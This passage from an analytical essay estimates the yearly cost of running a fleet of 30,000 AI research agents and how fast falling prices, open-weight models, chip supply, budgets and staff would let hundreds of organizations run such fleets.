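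*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) implies a similar price. It estimates that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and that selling a fifth of that computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the hours is 58 billion to 291 billion a year. If the low revenue estimate goes with the low number of hours, and the high with the high, an agent-hour costs about $45 at the low end and $18 at the high end. Anthropic's agents seem to call the model far less often than an agent that writes without a break, probably because they spend much of the hour waiting for code to run, so $7 is the better figure for research.

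### Jobs that cost more than expected

The price of a particular job is much harder to predict than the price of an hour. Of the 500 software repairs in Bai and colleagues' test, the most expensive used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only loosely. About 11% of the repairs that experts expected to take a developer over an hour used fewer tokens than the average repair expected to take under 15 minutes. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their advance estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual figures, and all of them tended to guess too low.

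The models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per repair for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably tell when a task is hopeless, so they keep trying and re-reading. In the runs that used more tokens, agents opened and edited the same files again and again. This matters more in research than in software repair because most research ideas don't work, and an agent that can't recognize when an idea won't work will spend most of its budget on it.

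In a large fleet, random differences in cost between runs mostly average out. If the standard deviation of one job's cost is as large as its average cost, the total for 10,000 independent jobs varies by only about 1%. But consistent underestimates don't average out, so an operator who budgeted from the models' own estimates would overspend however many agents it ran.

### The price of an hour of human work

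An agent-hour doesn't measure how much work the agent finishes. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked instead at the cost of having an agent do work that would take a person an hour. He started from a chart by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The chart showed how each model's horizon grew as METR raised the model's budget.

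Each model's horizon first grows faster than its spending and then levels off. Ord found the point on each curve where an hour of human-equivalent work cost least, which he calls the sweet spot, and compared it with the cost further along:

| Worker | Cheaper point, per human-equivalent hour | On longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its horizon levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
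| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |

On these figures, a 45-minute task costs about $10 with GPT-5 and a 2-hour task costs about $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. GPT-5 also fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon, so an operator who can spot failures and retry would pay around $480 per successful 2-hour task.

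Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially as horizons lengthen. If so, few people would pay for each new level of ability until its price falls. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 13 per year, the $240 task would cost $18 to $48 a year later.

The evidence covers only a handful of models, all from 2025 or earlier. Ord was puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's reasoning models looked next to Anthropic's and xAI's. METR's page suggested that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. This uncertainty affects GPT-5 and o3, the two most expensive models in the table. It doesn't affect the finding that, for a single model, short pieces of work are cheap and the cost rises quickly as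 the pieces grow, which is more useful to anyone running a fleet.

Agents can still be a bargain. An engineer paid $120 an hour earns $7 in three and a half minutes, so a $7 agent-hour is worth buying if it saves ten minutes of an engineer's time, even allowing some time to check the agent's work.

### The reference fleet

The reference fleet copies the number of agents that Anthropic reported. Thirty thousand agents running all year make 262.8 million agent-hours, so each dollar on the price of an agent-hour adds $263 million to the yearly bill:

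| Cost per agent-hour | Yearly cost of the fleet | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $0.71 | $185 million | Anthropic's example of an hour's light coding |
| $4 | $1.1 billion | 45 calls an hour, 131,000-token record |
| $7 | $1.8 billion | 45 calls an hour, 262,000-token record |
| $18 | $4.7 billion | Li and Bye, high end of their agent count |
| $45 | $11.8 billion | Li and Bye, low end of their agent count |

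The best estimate for a fleet running on a strong closed model is $1.8 billion a year at list prices, though half or twice that would not be surprising. Few organizations could pay that much, but it is a modest sum for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic would also pay its own costs instead of list prices. According to DeepSeek's published figures, R1's list prices are more than six times the cost of the chips. With a similar markup, the fleet would cost Anthropic about $300 million a year.

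The bill covers only the agents' tokens, not those used to monitor them. An online monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before they carry it out, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People look at around 50 of those. The fleet is also not equivalent to 30,000 independent researchers. On a scale developed by Epoch AI, Anthropic judged that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

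Outsiders can't easily check how much the fleet contributes. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

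There will be enough chips for many such fleets. Li and Bye's estimate of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night. The reference fleet is less than 0.1% of that, and 300 such fleets would need 9 million agents, or 5% to 27% of the total. The estimate rests on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' deployment. The chips also have other buyers. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million digital workers.

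Chips' capacity for agent work is growing faster than their arithmetic speed, because re-reading a long record depends on how much memory a chip has and how quickly it can move data. In Li's model, all the chips sold by mid-2026 could handle 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by a year earlier, while their combined peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. One GB300 does eight times the agent work of an H200. However, Li's test with Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput the model predicted for the GB300, and moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times.

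The choice of model makes a bigger difference than any of this. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. That is roughly 11 to 57 times as many agents per chip as with the top models. If prices fell in proportion, the reference fleet would cost between about $30 million and $160 million a year. Hundreds of companies and universities already spend that much on research, so automated research could spread soon if the cheaper agents are capable enough.

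### Benchmark scores and research ability

A cheap model that matches last year's leading model on an exam may not match it over a week of research. A direct test would give the same long research projects to an old leading model and a cheap newer one with the same benchmark scores, then compare their results and costs. The evidence so far is less direct and mixed.

AI engineering ability has risen along with scores on shorter tests, by several measures that Clark lists. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, and the best result rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up 2.9-fold in May 2025, Opus 4.5 sped it up 16.5-fold that November, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach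 a fourfold speedup. If a cheap model does match Opus 4.5, it can achieve a larger speedup than a researcher does in a day, and an operator could run thousands of copies.

Good work can also be cheap. In Bai and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repaired software accurately with relatively few tokens. By Ord's sweet spots, cheap agents suit short jobs, and Clark notes that one agent can now direct several others. An expensive model might therefore plan the research while cheap ones carry out the pieces. The planner has to divide the work well, though, and some problems can't be divided.

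In the same runs, Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per repair than GPT-5 and had the highest cost and lowest accuracy of the eight models. About half of its file operations repeated work on a file it had already handled. An organization that chose it for its open parameters would have paid more for fewer repairs. Kimi-K2 dates from 2025, and Moonshot has since replaced it, so its record may not hold for newer open-weight models. Its results still show that a model's reputation on short tests is a poor guide to its cost on long ones, even in software, where tests can check the result. Contamination and the brittleness of distilled models also make short tests a less reliable guide.

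Strong benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work from expensive models either. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of general capability, met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI researches AI, so the test is closer to an automated researcher's job than an exam is.

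Research with no fixed answer is harder still. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Anthropic's trial of automated alignment researchers went better. As Clark describes it, a researcher gave a team of agents a direction, and they found methods that beat the company's baseline on a problem in supervising AI systems. But that problem came with a score to improve, the trial was small, and the methods haven't yet carried over to a production model. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote in an Epoch AI article that AI can't yet automate AI research but will claim that it can.

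The argument's second premise, that research ability gets cheaper as benchmark scores do, therefore seems reasonable for AI engineering but is untested for open-ended research. For engineering, the best guide is the rate at which the price of software repair falls, rather than the faster rates for exams and mathematics. The software repair price falls by a factor of about 4.7 a year, though the interval around that estimate includes no decline at all. Open-ended research has no price to track yet because no model on sale can do it. If a leading model learns to do it, the price can start to fall from then.

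### Chips for experiments

Research agents also need chips to test their ideas on. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if a company runs millions of copies of an AI researcher on the same large group of chips that trained it, as is commonly imagined, the company has nowhere to train the next model.

Cheaper tokens don't make experiments cheaper. If each agent in the reference fleet uses one H100 for its experiments on average, at the October rent of $2.74 an hour, that adds $720 million a year to the $1.8 billion for tokens. A tenfold fall in token costs would then cut the token bill to about $180 million, but the total would fall less than threefold, from about $2.6 billion to $900 million. One chip per agent is an assumption, and research on large models would need many more. Better methods reduce the computing power a given experiment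 needs, but chip rents have been rising. The blog post *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the price of reserved H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026. At $5.97 an hour, one chip per agent would cost $1.6 billion a year, nearly as much as the agents' tokens.

Experiments also limit how much faster research can go. Kirgis and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

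overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents do half the work a hundred times faster and the rest continues at its old speed, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If they do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, it goes about nine times as fast. An organization with plenty of cheap agents and few chips would spend most of its time waiting for results.

Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, gives another reason why adding agents may help less than the size of the fleet suggests. He argues that more agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and his comparison at a billion agents extrapolates far beyond it. If he is right, the reference fleet is too demanding a standard. An organization with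 3,000 agents would pay a tenth as much, about $180 million a year at $7 an agent-hour, and might solve nearly as many of the hard problems, though it would do routine work more slowly.

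## Estimating when hundreds of organizations could run such a fleet

An organization that can't afford the reference fleet today can wait for it to get cheaper. Suppose the fleet costs C dollars a year when the first developer runs it, the organization can spend B dollars a year, and the price falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the fleet costs C / gᵗ. The organization can pay once that has fallen to B, so

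C / gᵗ = B

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

Take $1 billion for C, a round figure at the low end of the range for a fleet running on a strong closed model. The wait in years is then:

| Annual price factor | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (Emberson and Roodman's average) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 (exam questions, and close to software repair) | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 (better algorithms alone) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
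| 1.7 (Zhu's index, not like for like) | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The factor of 3 is close to what Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms. It would be a suitable rate if chips stopped getting cheaper to rent and sellers had no profit margin left to cut. Zhu's rate, 0.51 a year in logs, isn't comparable with the others because it covers the whole market, but it can be used to estimate how long the wait could be if prices fell much more slowly.

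The wait depends on the logarithm of the fleet's cost, so an error in the cost changes it relatively little. If the price falls by a factor of 5 each year and the fleet initially costs $1.8 billion, the best estimate at list prices, an organization with $100 million waits another 0.4 years, or 1.8 years in total. At $11.8 billion, the highest estimate, it waits 3.0 years in total. An error in g, the yearly factor, can matter more. The interval for software repair runs from 0.7 to 32, and if the true factor is 1 or less, the price never falls to the organization's budget.

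The fall in prices also slows over time. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, prices fall tenfold in about 7 months and a hundredfold in about 16. Both times are shorter than those in the top row of the table, though the rates don't come from research work.

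The formula also covers only the agents' tokens. Giving each of the 30,000 agents one H100 for experiments would cost about $720 million a year at October rents, and that cost falls with the price of computing power, which drops much more slowly than the price of tokens. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates, it would take about five years to reach $100 million, and only if rents follow the chips' performance, which they did not do in 2026. Once tokens got cheap enough, an organization with $100 million could spend half of it on renting about 2,100 H100s. It could then run the reference fleet, but with one chip for every 14 agents, much of the fleet would be waiting for chips.

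### Who has the money

Almost every organization would need a research budget of more than $100 million to spend $100 million on agents, because it also has to pay for existing staff, laboratories and other commitments. If an organization can spend a share s of its research budget R on the fleet, its agent budget is B = s × R, and the number of organizations that can pay for the fleet depends on how many have a research budget of at least the fleet's price divided by s.

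Very large research budgets are rare. In round figures, which are good only to the order of magnitude, about 20 companies in the world spend over $10 billion a year on research and development, about 250 spend over $1 billion and perhaps 1,500 spend over $100 million. That gives the following numbers of companies:

| Yearly price of the fleet | Spending 1% of research budget | Spending 10% | Spending all of it |
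|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One at most | 20 | 250 |
| $100 million | 20 | 250 | 1,500 |
| $10 million | 250 | 1,500 | Many thousands |

A few dozen governments each fund more than $1 billion of research a year, so they could also pay for a $100 million fleet with 10% of that money. Roughly 30 American universities spend over $1 billion a year on research, but most of that money comes as grants to individual laboratories, and the university can't redirect it. A university is therefore more likely to pay for a $10 million fleet than a $100 million one.

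The estimate is therefore that about 20 to 300 organizations could run a fleet that costs $100 million, and about 300 to 1,700 could run one that costs $10 million. At a 10% share, the first tenfold drop in price multiplies the number of companies by about 12 and the second by about 6. If the price falls by a factor of 5 a year, each tenfold drop takes 1.4 years.

This estimate depends most on the share of its research budget that each organization spends on the fleet. Spending 1% instead of 10% has the same effect as a tenfold higher price, so it delays each organization by 0.9 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, 1.4 years if they fall 5-fold and 2.1 years if they fall 3-fold. Hundreds of organizations could afford the fleet after 0.9 to 2.1 years if they spend 10%, and after 1.8 to 4.2 years if they spend 1%.

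The share of research budgets spent on agents may rise quickly once agents prove useful. According to Epoch AI, the list-price cost of the coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use has recently about doubled each month. Salaries give a sense of what other organizations might be willing to pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so a $100 million fleet costs as much as about 290 of them, and a $10 million fleet as much as about 29. If 30,000 agents could do the work of even a few hundred junior researchers, spending 10% of a large research budget on them would be easy to justify.

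OpenAI is a bad guide to other companies, however, because AI research is its business. Most of the 250 companies with billion-dollar research budgets develop drugs, cars, electronics or software. A drug company might run thousands of agents to design drugs and have no interest in building better AI. All of these companies count as capable organizations because they could run the fleet, but only some of them would use it to compete with AI developers.

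### How far open-weight models lag

An organization with enough money also needs a model that can do the research. If no developer will sell it one, it has to wait for an open-weight model of the same ability.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this wait with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for noise, it recalculated the index on resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. By this test, open-weight models were four months behind on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

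Counting an open model as caught up when it has a 5% chance of being better is generous. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so by central scores it was between five and eight months behind. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

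Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public scores, and the leading developers don't always release their best models. The second reason matters more here because the diffusion delay starts when the first developer runs the fleet, possibly months before anyone outside can test the model.

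### Lags on longer tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and some of its tests are long enough to resemble a research agent's work. The best open-weight model in AISI's July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks that it had to attack from start to finish, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

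The main simulated network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks, did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyberattacks when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long job going. If models stalled because they couldn't keep a long job going, the longer lag on the network is the better guide for research agents.

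Later measurements agree with the longer figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in cybersecurity, was 6 to 7 months behind, and a September estimate of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A lag of 4 to 7 months is therefore a reasonable estimate for now, and the upper half of that range is more likely.

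The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed models could easily grow. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. American limits on distillation and chips could also slow the next open-weight releases.

Developers may also stop releasing their models' parameters. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024. By April 2026, Epoch AI had reported that Meta's next generation of models would allegedly be closed, though the company apparently planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba was also showing signs of moving toward closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek-R1 came out. If every developer with a research-capable model kept it closed, the lag would have no upper limit, and organizations would depend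 on whoever was willing to sell access.

### Counting the lag once

Adding the lag to the wait in the first table counts part of the same delay twice. At a factor of 5, the sum for an organization with $100 million would be 24 months, with 17 for the price to fall and 7 for the open model.

The threshold price studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whoever made it. When an open-weight model matches a closed one at a lower price, the measured price falls on the day of its release. AISI's costs show how large that fall can be. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and, four months later, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second such comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Such releases produce much of the price decline that g measures.

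If the leader sells its model, an organization that will only run an open model waits until that model has been released and the fleet fits its budget. In the example, this takes 17 months, because the fleet doesn't fit the budget until 10 months after the open model's release.

The estimate is harder if the leader never sells its model, because no price exists until a second developer matches it. Organizations then have to wait for an open model to catch up, but that model starts at a lower price than the closed one would have had. If a $1 billion fleet costs 2.5 times less on the open model, as GLM-5.2's tasks did, it starts at about $400 million. At a fivefold decline per year, the cost reaches $100 million about 10 months later. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months gives a total of 14 to 17 months, close to what the formula gives without any lag. The 2.5 ratio comes from cyber tasks that the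 open model could already do reliably, so it may overstate the savings on harder work.

### Who owns the chips, and who can rent them

Few organizations own enough chips for such a fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s.

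But ownership isn't necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mostly from these same companies. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for December 2025 are:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
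| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6 million. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five leading developers probably used less than half. The rest do other work, such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating images and serving open-weight models.

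Chips for experiments would be the tightest constraint on 300 fleets. At one H100 per agent, the fleets would need 9 million H100s, nearly all the chips the five leaders weren't using at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, 9 million would be less than a fifth of the total. Running the agents would also take 5% to 27% of the world's agent capacity by the end of 2027. Three hundred organizations could therefore find the chips in principle, but they would have to outbid many other customers.

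The leading companies may take up the spare capacity first. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the running total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If both companies' computing power keeps growing a third faster than the world's, a 20% share becomes 30% after 1.4 years, 46% after 2.9 and 67% after 4.2 (three of the waits in the first table). Organizations that must wait longer for the price to fall would therefore also find a smaller share of the chips left. You offers this growth gap only as a naive illustration and doubts that such growth could continue for long without an economic transformation, since the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres.

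Much of the capacity is also under contract. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has committed to at least $518 billion of infrastructure over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. He also notes that some investors in the model developers sell them computing power. A cloud company with a stake in a leading developer has a reason to serve that developer first when chips are short. But a developer that has to pay for capacity it doesn't need will want to rent it out, as SpaceX has done with some of its data centres.

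### Export controls

The chips are also spread unevenly between countries. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents, and their share had been falling. The largest data centres differ even more in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

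Those figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. An outside estimate, which is very uncertain, is that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, enough to supply experiments for about three fleets. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American companies.

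Export controls therefore reduce the number of Chinese organizations that could run the fleet, but not to zero. A million H100 equivalents would cover the experiments of about 33 fleets if the chips had no other use. Because they have other uses, probably only a handful of large companies and one or two state programmes could run one. Buyers who have to use worse chips would also wait longer. If those chips make a fleet three times as expensive, the extra wait is 0.7 years when costs fall by a factor of 5 each year.

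### Staff

People also have to tell the agents what to work on and judge the results. If one person could direct 100 agents, the fleet would need 300 people. At an American salary of $350,000 each, they would cost $105 million a year, so an organization with a budget of $100 million couldn't pay them even if tokens were free. At the $100,000 to $200,000 that DeepSeek pays junior researchers, they would cost $30 million to $60 million. If one person could direct 1,000 agents, the staff would cost $10.5 million even at American salaries. The ratio is a guess, and each person should be able to direct more agents as the agents need less supervision, but staff could easily become the larger cost once tokens are cheap.

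Money may not be enough to hire them. According to Epoch AI, the richest developers pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and often poach senior people from rivals. A drug company or a ministry would have to compete with that. But small teams can achieve a lot with public information. A group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

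### How earlier capabilities spread

The closest precedent for spread among organizations is the training of models on the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the threshold for that scale at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4 was the first model to pass it, in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that over 30 had passed it by June 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 by name and another 22 that might qualify. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the amount of computation from benchmark scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known figures.

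The 33 models from those 27 months came from only 12 developers. Seven were American, three were Chinese, and the other two were Mistral of France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Cost can't fully explain why there were so few developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is on the list, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By the budget figures above, hundreds of companies could have paid that.

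Growth from 1 developer to 12 in 27 months is about threefold a year. At that pace, going from 1 to 300 would take a little over five years. Growth is slower at a lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts models that took at least 10²³ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold used above. There were 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with 94 more that probably qualified. Growth from 5 to 127 in four years is 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace the same increase from 1 to 300 would take about seven years. These figures count models, and the number of developers must have grown more slowly.

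Epoch AI expects the counts to keep growing, and warns that regulators who rely on a fixed threshold will have to either handle a large number of models or raise it. The largest operators can now reach the threshold easily. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. For an outsider, one run would mean renting about a twenty-third of that site for a month. The main obstacle was more likely that few organizations had the staff or a reason to train such a model when they could buy access to someone else's.

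Running a model is much easier than training one, and it has spread faster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, took over a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in four months. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's overall index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 from the previous December, but it was 4 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond and 3 behind on MMLU-Pro.

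Thirty thousand of those chips would have cost at most $75 million, so an organization with $100 million could already have bought one for every agent. It still would not have had the reference fleet, because a small model that matches an older leading model on exams may fail on long jobs, and a consumer chip has too little memory to hold both the model and a long working record.

The reference fleet should spread faster than GPT-4-scale training did, because it doesn't require training a model, but more slowly than running a model on one's own computer, because it requires far more money, chips and staff. The price formula implies that hundreds of organizations could pay for the fleet one to four years after its cost falls to $1 billion a year. The number of developers grew slowly after GPT-4, which is a reason to expect the later part of that range, with dozens of capable organizations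 rather than hundreds in the first two years.

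## Whether followers catch up when the leaders also gain

If an organization can run the reference fleet one to four years after the leader could, it has reached a fixed level of ability, but it hasn't necessarily closed the gap. Prices fall for the leader too, and the leader can use those years to move on to something better.

### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relation between money and ability with a single function:

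p = f(i)

Here i is what an actor spends on computing power, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f is how efficiently that spending produces performance. Better chips and better algorithms raise f. An increase in f that everyone can use has two effects at once: actors can reach the same p with a smaller i (the access effect) or a higher p with the same i (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues wrote about training, but the same reasoning applies to running agents. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion a year on research agents and a follower spends $100 million. Take three levels of ability, A, B and C. On any given date, a fleet at level B costs ten times as much as one at level A, and a fleet at level C costs ten times as much as one at level B. All three prices fall fivefold a year.

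| Time | Fleet at A | Fleet at B | Fleet at C | Leader can run | Follower can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | A | Below A |
| 1.4 years | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | B | A |
| 2.9 years | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | C | B |

The follower reaches every level 1.4 years after the leader. The lag is ln(10) / ln(5), the same formula that gave the wait for the reference fleet. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the lag would be 0.9 years. Faster price declines shorten the lag but can't remove it.

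The lag grows if the leader keeps raising its budget. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, which works out to about 2.8 times as much each year. If the leader in the example triples its spending each year while the follower's stays the same, the lag is 1.4 years at level A, 2.0 at B and 2.6 at C. The lag also grows if the leader keeps its methods secret and its costs therefore fall faster than the follower's. If the leader's costs fall fivefold a year but the follower's fall only fourfold, the lag is 1.7 years at A and 2.1 at C. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

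A ceiling on useful performance has the opposite effect. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program is worth very little. If B were the highest level that mattered, the follower in the example would catch up after 2.9 years. Some parts of AI engineering, such as rerunning the code behind a published paper, may have such ceilings, but research as a whole has no obvious one. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can sometimes keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building the model into products that are inconvenient to leave.

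Some improvements also favour one effect over the other. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Epoch AI argued that distillation mostly produces an access effect, because it makes an existing ability cheaper. DeepSeek's V3 model introduced a more compact key-value cache and better ways of dividing work among experts, which Epoch AI expects to improve even the largest models. A leader can therefore use a follower's published methods to extend its own lead.

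### Why the newest models cost more while old scores get cheaper

The price study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell while the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Both can happen at once. Suppose this year's best model costs $100 to run on a benchmark. A year later, prices have fallen fivefold, so the same score costs $20. A new model gets a better score but needs fifteen times as much computation as the old one. It would have cost $1,500 at the old prices and costs $300 at the new ones, three times what the best model cost a year earlier.

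The range of 3 to 18 is rough because the dataset contains few record-setting models, with seven on GPQA Diamond and five each on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Some evaluations have become very expensive. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how fast scores improve if the budget stays fixed, which is the follower's situation. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost roughly halved the rate of improvement among models on the Pareto frontier, and the best models under a low cost limit have stopped improving. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run reached about the score that a $1.00 model had reached three months earlier. That was probably unusually fast, since their estimate that costs fall 11.7-fold a year implies that a tenfold difference in budget takes about 11 months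 to make up.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, frontier scores rose only 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores. The difference was similar on AIME, at 14%, but reached 48% on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped most with mathematics and code, and that it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. This is good news for followers that want research agents, though the software data are sparse.

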